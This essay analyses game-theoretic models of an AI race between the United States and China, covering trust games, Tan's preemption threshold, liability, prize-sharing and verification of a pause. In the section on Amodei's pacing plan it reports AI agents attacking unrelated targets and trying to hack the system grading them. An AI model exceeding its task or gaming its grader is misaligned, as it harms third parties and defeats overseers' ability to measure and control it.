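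The game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. Suppose one racer lowers each side's payoff by 3 and two lower it by 5. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 1.4 by holding back. Holding back is also better when China shows restraint, so it is the best American policy whatever China does.

Other costs produce a game of chicken, in which each country wants to race only if the other holds back. Suppose the cost is 1 if one country races and 4 if both do. A country gets 6.6 by racing alone, more than the 6 it gets if both hold back. But if China races, the United States gets 3.4 by holding back and only 2 by racing.

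In a game of chicken, American officials could have good reason to insist that they will race whatever happens, because if China believed them, its best reply would be to hold back. The tactic fails if Chinese leaders make the same commitment first or doubt the American one, and both countries then end up with a payoff of 2. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI, but they assume that a second racer adds no shared danger, so shared danger cannot create a game of chicken in their model.

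### Choosing again and again

Countries can revise their AI policies many times before anyone builds AGI. In the repeated version of RAND's model, they choose again in every round. AGI may arrive in any round, which ends the game. Until then, both countries collect returns from the AI they already have.

If the two countries face the same choice repeatedly, each can punish the other for racing. Under a rule called a grim trigger, each country holds back for as long as the other does, but races permanently once the other races. A country that races first has an advantage for only one round before its rival responds.

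Suppose each round's returns are the same whatever the countries do. Restraint then lasts if c exceeds the dividing line multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives before the rival responds. If that chance is 10 per cent, the line falls from 1.6 to 0.16. A cost of 1, which produced a prisoner's dilemma when the countries chose only once, is now easily enough to sustain restraint.

This result depends on how soon AGI is likely to arrive and how quickly each country can detect a breach. If AGI has a 70 per cent chance of arriving in each round, the cost must exceed 1.12, so a cost of 1 is too small. It is also too small if the chance is 10 per cent a round but the rival takes ten rounds to notice the breach, because AGI then has a 65 per cent chance of arriving first. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain in the last stage before AGI, when it may matter most. If both countries expect restraint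 to collapse at that stage, the threat of a future race deters breaches less in earlier stages, because the race will come anyway.

The returns before AGI matter too. Mutual restraint is easier to sustain if it leaves both countries better off in each round than a mutual race would, perhaps because they waste less money and trade more. If racing brings better products and faster growth, each country has another reason to break the agreement. Abraham and colleagues find that when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, these returns largely determine whether restraint can last.

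The forum post *Why I think pause is impossible* says that calls for a coordinated pause rely on the folk theorem, a result in game theory that patient players can sustain cooperation if their game continues indefinitely. The post argues that superintelligence is different because the first country to reach it could end the game forever.

RAND's repeated model partly answers this objection, because restraint can last in it even though AGI ends the game. But the objection is strong if both countries know when the end will come. In a prisoner's dilemma, nobody can punish a breach in the last round, so both countries race in it. They then have nothing to lose by racing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In a trust game, restraint can last even when the end is known, because neither country gains by racing in the last round if the other holds back.

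### A model with unequal countries

Roussel and colleagues allow one country to be ahead of the other and make the danger depend on who wins. Each country either races or pauses temporarily, so a country that pauses can still win. The payoffs for a safe win, a safe loss and a catastrophe are the same as in the basic calculation.

The model uses a safety level, s, which is the chance that the winner's system does not cause a catastrophe. It is 1 for a country that paused and 0.85 for one that raced. A country's expected payoff is:

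**Chance of winning × [own s − (1 − own s)C] + chance of losing × [rival's s × (1 − W) − (1 − rival's s)C]**

Racing also improves a country's chance of winning. This boost is b = (1 − s) ÷ σ, where σ is technological uncertainty. Racing while the other country pauses multiplies a country's odds of winning by e^b, where e is about 2.718. With σ at 0.1, b is 1.5 and the odds rise by a factor of about 4.5. If the two countries are equally capable, the racer then has an 82 per cent chance of winning.

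Each country has two thresholds for C. Above the lower one it prefers to pause if its rival pauses, and above the higher one it prefers to pause even if its rival races. Let q be the chance that the rival would win if both made the same choice. The thresholds are:

- **Pause if the rival pauses:** C > qW(1 − e^−b) ÷ (1 − s) − 1
- **Pause even if the rival races:** C > qsW(e^b − 1) ÷ (1 − s) − 1

Each country has two thresholds. When the countries are equally capable, q is 0.5 for both, so their thresholds are the same. In a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1), the thresholds are 1.59 and 8.86. If C is below 1.59, both countries race, whatever each expects the other to do. Between 1.59 and 8.86 they are in a trust game, and above 8.86 each does better to pause even if the other races.

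The trust game covers such a wide range because pausing alone achieves so little. If China races, an American pause cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to 12 per cent, since China would probably win with its less safe system. The pause also cuts America's chance of winning from 50 to 18 per cent, so only a country with an extreme fear of catastrophe would pause alone.

A smaller winner's advantage makes restraint easier. With W at 0.7, the thresholds fall to 0.81 and 5.91. The earlier example of powerful AI and a hostile China had a W of 0.81 and a C of 1. That C is below the lower threshold of 1.10, so in this model racing is the best choice whatever China does. With the less hostile China, W was 0.27, and the same C produces a trust game.

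When one country is ahead, the laggard has more reason to race and the leader has less. The next table returns to W = 1 and shows the range of C for each outcome.

| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Both race | Trust game | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | never | above 8.86 |
| 70% | below 2.63 | 2.63 to 4.92 | never | above 4.92 |
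| 90% | below 0.97 | never | 0.97 to 3.66 | above 3.66 |

A leader with a 90 per cent chance of winning can pause while the laggard races and still win about two times in three. If C is 3, pausing is better for the leader than racing, because it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15 to 5 per cent. A country with a large lead may therefore have good reason to pause even if it doesn't trust its rival. With a smaller lead, as in the middle row, it may have to rely on the rival's restraint.

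The laggard may also have a reason to stop. *Pause from behind*, another forum post, argues that under certain conditions the country that is behind should give up the race and credibly signal that it has, which the post calls "losing heroically". The table supports part of this. When the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning and C is above 3.66, the laggard does better by giving up its small chance of an upset than by racing.

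These thresholds are very sensitive to σ, which nobody has measured. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the thresholds for equal countries and W = 1 fall from 1.59 to 0.76 and from 8.86 to 2.16. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formula the two countries' chances of winning always add up to 100 per cent, so σ works more like luck, and a higher σ means that extra speed has less effect on who wins.

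Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms is very different but produces the same sequence of outcomes. At low risk, lasting restraint is impossible; at middling risk, racing and restraint are both stable; and at high risk, only restraint is stable. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2 and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. If safety knowledge advances half as fast as AI can, lasting restraint becomes possible at a disaster rate of 0.5, and racing stops being stable at 1. If safety knowledge advances nine-tenths as fast, those thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Better safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, because a firm that stays within the safe limit gives up less growth.

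Roussel and colleagues also argue that mutual restraint is becoming more plausible because people increasingly recognise how bad it would be to lose control of AI. They cite open letters from researchers, a declaration on AI risks signed by 28 countries in 2023, new government safety institutes, and polls. In one poll, 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. This is good evidence of concern, but much weaker evidence about C. A person can think a disaster likely without having compared it with defeat by China, and American polls are no evidence of how Chinese leaders would compare the two.

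### How fear of a race can start one

In a trust game, the best American policy depends on how likely China is to race. The next table gives American payoffs in the Roussel model for equal countries, with C = 3, W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States pauses** | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| **United States races** | 0.33 | −0.03 |

Pausing is better by 0.17 if China pauses, and racing is better by 0.16 if China races. Pausing is therefore the better policy only if the chance that China races is below about 52 per cent. Two officials who agree about everything else should choose differently if one puts that chance at 30 per cent and the other at 70 per cent. The break-even chance rises with the fear of catastrophe, from 21 per cent when C is 2 to 80 per cent when C is 5.

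The 52 per cent rule still depends on China's chance of racing being the same whatever the United States does. If that chance is 60 per cent, racing is worth 0.12 and pausing 0.09. But if the chance is 60 per cent when the United States pauses and 90 per cent when it races, racing is worth only 0.01, while pausing is still worth 0.09. Pausing is then clearly better, even though China would probably race anyway.

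If Chinese leaders have the same payoffs, they will race when they think the chance of America racing is above 52 per cent. An American government that wrongly expects China to race can therefore cause a race. It speeds up its own programme, China sees this and responds, and each country ends up with −0.03 instead of 0.50. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar trap, in which countries race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off.

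The Americans may then take China's response as proof that they were right, even though they couldn't tell whether China had always intended to race or was only reacting to them. American restraint would reveal which was true, but it could hurt the United States if China was determined to race.

Political scientists call the general problem a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence but may feel compelled to if the story of a race becomes widely accepted.

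Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case against racing depends on the possibility of provoking China. In their revised game, mutual restraint gives each country a payoff of 3, a mutual race gives each 1, and a country that races alone gets 3 while the other gets 0. They conclude that racing is no longer a dominant strategy. But racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race.

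Their conclusion therefore depends on their further claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race. With their numbers, if American racing raised China's chance of racing from 20 to 80 per cent, racing would be worth 1.4 and holding back 2.4. They don't say what to do about a rival that is certain to race regardless, because they consider that unrealistic.

Fear can also spread when neither government wants a race but each is unsure of the other. Suppose each thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that its rival sets C at 1, a 35 per cent chance that it sets C at 2, and a 40 per cent chance that it sets C at 3. Using the break-even chances above, the fear spreads in three steps:

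1. A government with C at 1 races whatever it expects, so each country faces at least a 25 per cent chance that its rival will race.
2. This is above 21 per cent, so a government with C at 2 also races. The chance of facing a racing rival rises to 60 per cent.
3. This is above 52 per cent, so a government with C at 3 races as well.

Both countries are certain to race, although three-quarters of the possible governments would have paused if they had been sure the other side would too. If there were only a 15 per cent chance that the rival set C at 1, a government with C at 2 could safely pause, and the fear would not have to spread.

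*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a similar problem. Two firms would each prefer to stop if the other stopped, but each suspects that its rival may be irrational and never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is moderate, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. The model may also apply to states.

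Better information does not always help in that model. If a firm can quickly see that its rival has stopped, it may prefer to keep going and let the rival take the risk of stopping first. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can therefore make an early stop less stable. Very fast detection makes it stable again, because a firm that stops can expect its rival to follow almost at once.

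In a trust game, a country could also break the deadlock by pausing first. In the example with C at 3, if the United States paused and China could see this, China would get 0.50 by pausing and 0.33 by racing. But in a prisoner's dilemma, China would take advantage of the pause by racing. Pausing first is also dangerous if China doubts that the pause is real, so this approach depends on verification methods that both sides trust.

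### The stag hunt

Trust games are also called stag hunts, after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the others chase rabbits catches nothing.

In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (January 2026), Babic and Wong argue that competition over AI resembles a stag hunt more than a race. They compare a race to the game of chicken in the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, in which two teenagers drive towards a cliff and the first to swerve loses. One driver can win only if the other loses. AI models are different, they argue, because one person's use does not prevent another's. For example, anyone can download and run DeepSeek's models. For Babic and Wong, the stag, or reward for cooperating, is both shared commercial gains and the prevention of mistakes, such as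 an escalating conflict that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other.

Their argument fits AI as a product better than AI as a source of power. Two countries can use the same model to design medicines, but they cannot each have a decisive strategic advantage over the other. If a lead in AI is likely to become lasting power, the conflict remains even though models can be copied. The trust game does not depend on their argument, however. The Roussel model produces a trust game even when the winner takes everything, because a catastrophe would hurt both countries.

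Cooperation is not easy even if the contest is a stag hunt, because two hunters who both prefer the stag may still end up with rabbits if each doubts the other will help. If a share of the stag is worth 3 and a rabbit is worth 1, a hunter should wait for the stag only if the chance that the other will help is above one-third. If a rabbit is worth 2, the chance has to be above two-thirds.

### What two-player models leave out

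All these models treat the United States and China as single rational players, but neither country is one. Roussel and colleagues describe a country's internal politics as a set of "nested games". An American president, for example, is also trying to keep their party in power and faces an election every four years, so policies that bring quick results are attractive even if they harm the country later.

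This can change which game a government is playing. Suppose the true C is 3, which makes the contest a trust game in the Roussel example. If a president gives catastrophe half its true weight because they expect it to come after they leave office, they will act as if C were 1.5. That is below the threshold of 1.59, so the president will race even if China is certain to pause.

Government policy can also be inconsistent. Babic and Wong point out that President Trump declared in July 2025 that America would win the AI race, but in December allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China in return for a 25 per cent fee. A government that cared only about winning would be unlikely to allow those sales. Rendall and colleagues see the repeated loosening of export controls as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing. American actions therefore give Chinese leaders mixed evidence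 of American intentions, and American officials have the same difficulty judging China's.

Companies make mutual restraint even harder. In RAND's model, governments direct the development of AI, but a government may be unable to stop its companies from competing. Suppose three American companies could each build a dangerous system, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of breaking a national policy of restraint. The chance that at least one breaks it is 49 per cent. With a fourth company, the chance rises to 59 per cent, above the 52 per cent threshold at which China would do better to race. China could then have good reason to race even if it fully trusted the American government.

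Domestic politics can also work against a race. Voters who want superintelligence delayed could push a government towards restraint, and companies that sell to the other country have a reason to oppose conflict with it. Treating each country as a single player therefore does not clearly favour one policy, but it makes any precise threshold doubtful.

Both models also end when one country builds the decisive AI. Roussel and colleagues note that the loser might continue and build an unsafe system. A careful winner would still face the danger it had paused to avoid, unless it could persuade or force the loser to stop. This possibility makes pausing alone less attractive, but it also weakens the case for racing, because coming first would no longer end the danger from a careless rival.

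## Why greater danger may fail to stop a race already under way

In the RAND and Roussel models, fear of catastrophe can hold two rivals back. In his model, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025, revised May 2026), the finance scholar David Tan argues that this fear may have no effect once a race is under way. He reasons that a country cannot escape an AI disaster by letting its rival go first if the disaster would ruin both countries whichever of them caused it.

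The model covers the end of the race, in which two countries are close to AGI and each must decide when to deploy a system that may be unsafe. The game ends when one country deploys. That country is the leader, and the other is the follower.

### How the disaster cancels out

The payoffs depend on five quantities:

- V is the value of AGI that works safely.
- π is the probability that the system is safe. It rises with time spent on safety research, but by less each year.
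- D is the cost of a disaster to each country.
- I is the leader's investment cost.
- S is the follower's share of the prize.

If the system is safe, the two countries divide V. If it is unsafe, each loses D. Their expected payoffs are therefore:

**Leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I**

**Follower = SπV − (1 − π)D**

A country should deploy first if leading is worth more than following. To find the point where they are worth the same, Tan sets the two payoffs equal. The expected cost of disaster, (1 − π)D, appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves (1 − S)πV − I = SπV. Solving for V gives the preemption threshold, the value of AGI above which each country would rather deploy than let the other do so:

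**Preemption threshold = I ÷ [(1 − 2S)π]**

D does not appear in this formula, so a worse disaster does not delay deployment. Similarly, C drops out of the basic calculation when racing does not increase the probability of catastrophe.

The disaster does matter if a country compares deploying with a world in which nobody deploys, which is worth 0. The leader's payoff is above 0 only when V exceeds the break-even threshold:

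**Break-even threshold = [I + (1 − π)D] ÷ [(1 − S)π]**

When V lies between the two thresholds, a rational country deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

The table shows the thresholds for two sizes of disaster, assuming that the follower gets no prize, the investment costs 1 and the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. The last row counts both countries' losses, as a planner acting for both would.

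| | Disaster costs 10 | Disaster costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption threshold | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Leader's break-even threshold | 3.75 | 26.25 |
| Break-even threshold for both countries combined | 6.25 | 51.25 |

If V is 2 and the harm from a disaster is 10, the leader expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = −1.4, and the follower expects −2. Both expect to lose, but deploying is better by 0.6 than letting the rival deploy. If the harm is 100, the payoffs fall to −19.4 and −20, and deploying is still better by 0.6.

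The countries might deploy before V reaches 2. As AI becomes more valuable, V passes 1.25 first, and each country then has reason to deploy before the other. At that point the leader and the follower both expect a payoff of −2, so racing has eliminated the advantage of coming first.

Tan places the current race between the United States and China inside the suicide region, but he does not estimate V, π or D. In a January 2026 article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, he writes that both governments see defeat as worse than a high risk of catastrophe. His model does not depend on that assumption. In the example, a safe defeat is worth 0 and a disaster is worth −10, so both countries would much rather be defeated than ruined, but they still deploy because holding back does not protect them from ruin.

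### Would a smaller disaster change anything?

Tan doubts the common view that a limited AI disaster would frighten governments into cooperating, because a government that raised its estimate of D would still have a preemption threshold of 1.25.

But a disaster would probably also show governments that AI systems fail more often than they had thought. If their estimate of π, the probability that a system is safe, fell from 80 to 50 per cent, the preemption threshold would rise from 1.25 to 2, because an unsafe system brings the leader no prize. The probability of a disaster therefore affects the decision even though its cost cancels out. Tan's formula does not fully support his statement in the Lowy Institute article that "the rational move is to ignore the risk".

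### Believing one's own side is safer

So far both countries' systems have been equally safe. If a country thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, the disaster terms no longer cancel. With no prize for the follower, the preemption threshold becomes:

**[I − D × (own π − rival's π)] ÷ own π**

Suppose a country thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 per cent chance. If a disaster would do 10 units of harm, going first reduces the expected harm by 10 × 0.1 = 1, which equals the investment. The preemption threshold falls from 1.25 to 0. The country would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it, to stop the rival from deploying a more dangerous system.

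Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". It grows with D, so the people who most fear a disaster have the strongest reason to hurry. His examples are Amodei, who has argued that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Musk, who presented his company xAI as a corrective to less trustworthy rivals.

A country that really is safer has a reason to go first. But both countries may believe they are the safer one, and at least one of them must be wrong. Relative safety is also hard to measure, yet beliefs about it have a large effect. In the example, a difference of 10 percentage points removes the threshold.

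Under the same formula, a country that thought its rival's system was safer than its own would become more cautious as the danger grew. If its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has 90 per cent, the threshold rises from 2.5 when the loss from a disaster is 10 to 13.75 when the loss is 100.

### What happens if the rival waits too

The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one country holds back, the other will immediately deploy a system that is just as likely to fail. If the rival would also wait, both countries could spend the extra time on safety research, and the risk of disaster would again count against racing.

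Suppose V is 2 and both countries wait until π reaches 95 per cent, after which each is equally likely to deploy first. If a disaster means a loss of 10, the leader expects 0.4 and the follower −0.5, an average of −0.05. This is much better than the −1.4 a country expects from deploying now. If a disaster means a loss of 100, a country expects −4.55 on average from waiting together, compared with −19.4 from deploying now.

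A country can't be sure that its rival will wait, but holding back may still be the better choice. If the loss from a disaster is set at 10, holding back is better when the chance that the rival also waits is above about 31 per cent. If the loss is set at 100, the threshold falls to about 4 per cent. Greater danger therefore does encourage restraint once there is some chance that the rival will respond to it.

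There is some evidence that rivals respond to each other, as the players did in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment. In Gan's model of competing AI companies, when one company adopts the slower pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow down partway.

Pausing can also reduce the danger when only the leader chooses to do it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower gets most of its initial progress from the leader's work, so it slows down when the leader stops and needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. If the leader pauses for those 12 months and continues its safety research, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 80 to 29 per cent, close to the 27 per cent if both countries pause. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country completes its most advanced system. If the other country carries on and can still cause a disaster, a pause achieves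 far less.

Tan's assumption is most plausible in the last days of a race, when both countries have a system ready and neither has time to react to the other, and much less plausible a year earlier.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

In a nuclear standoff, a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Tan explains that his AGI race differs because of what each country gets if it waits. A country that does not start a nuclear war normally survives, so waiting is worth about 0. In the AGI race, a country that waits is still exposed to its rival's mistake.

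In the nuclear case, let V be the value of defeating the enemy, π the chance that a first strike destroys all its weapons, D the damage from the war if the strike fails, and I the attacker's loss whether or not it succeeds. An attack is worthwhile only if V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D] ÷ π, which rises with D. If the enemy can almost certainly retaliate, π is very low. With π at 10 per cent and I at 1, V would have to exceed 100 if D were 10, and 910 if D were 100.

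This contrast depends on expectations as well as on the technology. A government convinced that its enemy was about to launch would also have a reason to strike first, however terrible the war. Missile submarines reduced that pressure in the Cold War because a country that could retaliate after an attack had less reason to strike first. If each country in an AGI race were confident that the other was not about to deploy, waiting would also be worth about 0, and neither would deploy until V reached the break-even threshold of 3.75 or 26.25.

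### Starting a race and leaving one

Tan says his results differ from RAND's because the two models address different questions. RAND's researchers ask whether countries should start racing while mutual restraint is still possible. Tan asks whether a country should deploy once its rival is already accelerating. High danger could therefore be a good reason not to start a race but not enough reason to stop one already under way.

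But in some models of races already under way, danger also produces restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider two racing firms that can each stop for good. If one stops and the other sees it at once, any further danger comes only from the remaining firm. Because disaster now happens only if that firm continues, it stops once the danger outweighs the extra profit. Its rival expects this and is therefore willing to stop first.

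In one of their examples, doubling the initial danger halves the longest time the firms race, and quadrupling it makes them stop immediately. But if the firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, they may race until disaster strikes. So whether danger restrains a race depends both on whether the race has begun and on whether a rival has time to see restraint and respond.

The effect of greater danger depends heavily on what a country can achieve by pausing, as comparing Tan's model with the one by Roussel and colleagues shows. If V is 2, disasters with losses of 10 and 100 in Tan's model correspond roughly to a C of 5 and 50 in the Roussel model. For equal countries in a winner-takes-all contest, the Roussel model produces a trust game when C is 5, and when C is 50 each country does better to pause even if the other races. In Tan's model, both countries deploy in either case. The results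 differ because a country that pauses in the Roussel model may still win with a safe system, which lowers the risk for everyone, while a country that waits in Tan's model lets its rival win.

### Liability and a shared prize

Since Tan thinks that fear of disaster cannot stop the race, he proposes changing the payoffs. One remedy would make the deploying country liable. It would deposit money beforehand and lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Only the leader would pay, so the liability would not cancel out. Tan calculates that it should be twice one country's loss from a disaster, because two countries would suffer. In the example, a liability of 20 or 200 raises the preemption threshold to the combined break-even level of 6.25 or 51.25.

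The deposit could be smaller than this. In Tan's formula, a country pays the liability only if its system proves unsafe, but under the rule he proposes, it would lose its deposit for deploying without a certificate even if nothing went wrong. A guaranteed loss of 4 deters as much as a 20 per cent chance of losing 20.

A government could impose such a rule on its own companies, but nobody could easily impose it on the United States or China. Both countries would have to trust whoever held the deposit, and one that won a decisive strategic advantage might take its money back. Tan concedes that no country could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, and that a leader might accept losing the deposit in exchange for dominance. He sees liability as most useful against severe but survivable accidents, where even a partial deposit would delay unsafe deployment.

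His other remedy is to share the prize, which makes coming second less frightening. The follower's share must be at least (1 − π)D ÷ [I + 2(1 − π)D] to raise the preemption threshold to the combined break-even level. That is 40 per cent if the loss from a disaster, D, is 10, and about 49 per cent if it is 100. With equal shares, neither country would gain by deploying first. Smaller shares also help. A 20 per cent share, for example, raises the threshold from 1.25 to about 2.1.

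Tan suggests a treaty under which the winner would share part of its gains from AGI. But the loser would have to rely on the winner's promise when it could no longer enforce it. Money is also easier to share than military dominance. Such a treaty is therefore most credible when AI brings mainly economic gains, and least credible when the winner would take everything.

Countries could avoid relying on a later promise by sharing the technology as they develop it. Gan finds that if competing companies all published their advances immediately, none could get ahead and they would slow to the pace that was best for them as a group. Rival governments would find this much harder, because they would have to reveal their most valuable military research.

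Both remedies also require each country to check what the other is doing. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that the United States and China begin by exchanging information about the locations of major data centres and the abilities of unreleased AI systems, to build enough trust for mutual verification. Tan agrees that monitoring would calm the race while both countries were far from AGI. Near the end of the race, though, monitoring could show the trailing country that it was about to lose and push it to deploy an unsafe system first. He therefore recommends combining verification with a shared prize.

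Without a court to punish cheating, countries that agreed to pause would have to rely partly on the threat to resume racing if the other cheated. *Agreements Have a Clock* gives an example in which the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if one country advances and 40 per cent if both do. A country that catches its rival cheating gains 1.2 by resuming, because it recovers a chance of control over AI, and loses 0.8 through higher costs and greater danger, so its threat is credible. But if it valued its survival, apart from any control over AI, more than three times as highly as the example assumes, it would do better to stay paused, and its rival could cheat without fearing a response.

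## Options between racing and stopping

The case for racing looks strongest when the only alternative is for the United States to stop while China continues. Speaker Johnson's argument against a moratorium, which Qi reports, rests on that comparison. Some critics of the race agree, including Bauschard, who accepts that the United States "cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues".

The worked example shows how poor an option a lone stop is. Racing gave the United States an 80 per cent chance of coming first, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if AI is powerful and 1.5 per cent if it is modest. Suppose that stopping leaves a 10 per cent chance of coming first, because China might fail, and that China's own project carries a risk of 10 per cent or 1 per cent. With the cost of catastrophe, C, at 1, the expected values are:

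| | Racing | Stopping alone |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI, hostile China | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Powerful AI, less hostile China | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Modest AI, hostile China | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Modest AI, less hostile China | 0.96 | 0.93 |

Racing comes out ahead of stopping alone for good in every row, but few people propose stopping that way. Opponents of racing can make the opposite mistake by comparing it with a perfect mutual pause that nobody knows how to achieve. The realistic options lie between stopping alone and a perfect mutual pause, and each changes the probability of winning, the risk of catastrophe, the winner's advantage or the chance that China races. The numbers used to compare them here are again illustrative.

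### Keeping a lead and spending part of it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development without halting it. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026 because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. The second was an alarming incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a large group of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group could take over much of the internet.

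He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Researchers can now study these faults directly, and he believes an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
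2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A government could want these tools even if it had not yet decided to slow down.

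In his November essay, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model and submit to outside testing, and the government could block dangerous training or releases. The 60-to-90-day waiting period would become compulsory. Anthropic's 14-day wait and training delay, which use up little lead time, are first steps towards following these rules voluntarily.

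Whether this is better than racing depends on how much of its lead the United States gives up and how much safety it gains. If the uncertainty in the lead is 12 months, as assumed earlier, an 80 per cent chance of winning corresponds to a lead of about ten months. Giving up two of those months lowers the chance to 75 per cent. With powerful AI and a hostile China, that is worth doing if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by at least 1.9 percentage points, from 15 to 13.1 per cent. If China is less hostile, a cut of 0.6 points is enough.

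A full year's delay is much harder to justify on these numbers. It would lower America's chance of winning to 44 per cent. If China is hostile, racing would still be slightly better than waiting, even if the delay removed all danger from AI. If China is less hostile, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI to about 10 per cent.

This is why Amodei combines a slowdown with tighter limits on China's access to chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills for this purpose. If such measures added eight months to the lead, the United States would have a 69 per cent chance of winning after a year's delay. The delay would then be better than racing under the same controls if it cut the risk from 15 per cent to below about 5.6 per cent. That is a large reduction, but not an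 absurd one if Amodei is right about what researchers could do with the time.

Lifland doubts that he is, and thinks the American lead is too short to give enough time. Lifland supports the audits and waiting periods but prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research to rules that apply when a model reaches a dangerous ability. Officials would enforce a cap by measuring computing power, but a rule based on ability requires them to judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and the science of risk assessment is still poor. Anthropic hopes to lead other companies towards safer practices by staying at the frontier, but Mowshowitz argues that this also encourages them to race to superintelligence.

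David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, criticised the November plan from the opposite direction. He called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company was seeking rules that would suit itself. Johnson thought companies could regulate themselves. The White House had by then chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

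Sacks may be right about Anthropic's interests, but his charge is not an argument about risk, since rules that benefit a market leader can also make AI safer. Under the voluntary approach, a company that slows down alone may lose customers. A law removes that pressure inside the United States, but it also gives officials a tool they could misuse or apply badly. Lifland accepts that risk because he thinks it is better than leaving the decision to the companies.

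Officials in Beijing attacked the plan as an attempt to hold China back. Qi quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade institute linked to the Chinese government, as saying that the United States always assumes others will do to it what it would do to them. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, according to Stan. The plan's chip controls lengthen the lead that the United States can use up, but they may also make China more determined to race and less willing to sign an agreement. Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China chose not to slow down.

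If AI turns out to be only modestly powerful, a delay has less danger to remove. Giving up two months of the lead over a hostile China would be worthwhile only if it cut a 1.5 per cent risk by almost a third. If China is less hostile, a cut of a tenth would be enough. Light safety rules that shorten the lead by only days would easily be worthwhile in either case.

### A verified agreement with China

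A longer slowdown is safer if China slows down too. An agreement lowers both the chance that China races and the risk of catastrophe, but it can leave the United States badly exposed if China cheats. The two governments would therefore have to decide what to check to detect cheating.

Chips are the easiest part to monitor. Training the most capable models takes very large numbers of chips, and only a few companies can make them. Inspectors could count the chips that leave each factory and follow them to registered data centres. The 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles used a similar method. For years, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

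The next task is to learn what the chips are doing. Satellites cannot show this, so inspectors would need to examine computer records or attach monitoring devices, and neither government would like to give a rival's inspectors that access. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to making any limit on pace verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But a Chinese laboratory does not have to accept American evaluators the way an American bank has to accept its regulator.

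Limits on research are the hardest to verify. Better methods let developers train the same model with fewer chips, so a hidden cluster that is too small to matter this year might be large enough to matter in five years. An agreement that limited only computing power would therefore become less effective over time. An agreement that also limited research could be broken by a few dozen people in an ordinary office, and enforcing it would require monitoring what scientists think about and write down.

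A country that cheats on an AI agreement has to keep its project secret until it succeeds. Suppose inspectors' chip records have a 40 per cent chance of exposing a hidden project each year, satellites and electricity data another 40 per cent, and spies or whistleblowers 30 per cent. If the methods are independent, their combined chance is about 75 per cent a year. A project that needs two years has a 94 per cent chance of being caught, but one that needs six months has about a 50 per cent chance. Verification works better while superintelligence is still some way off, because a hidden project would take longer to finish. This is an argument for negotiating early.

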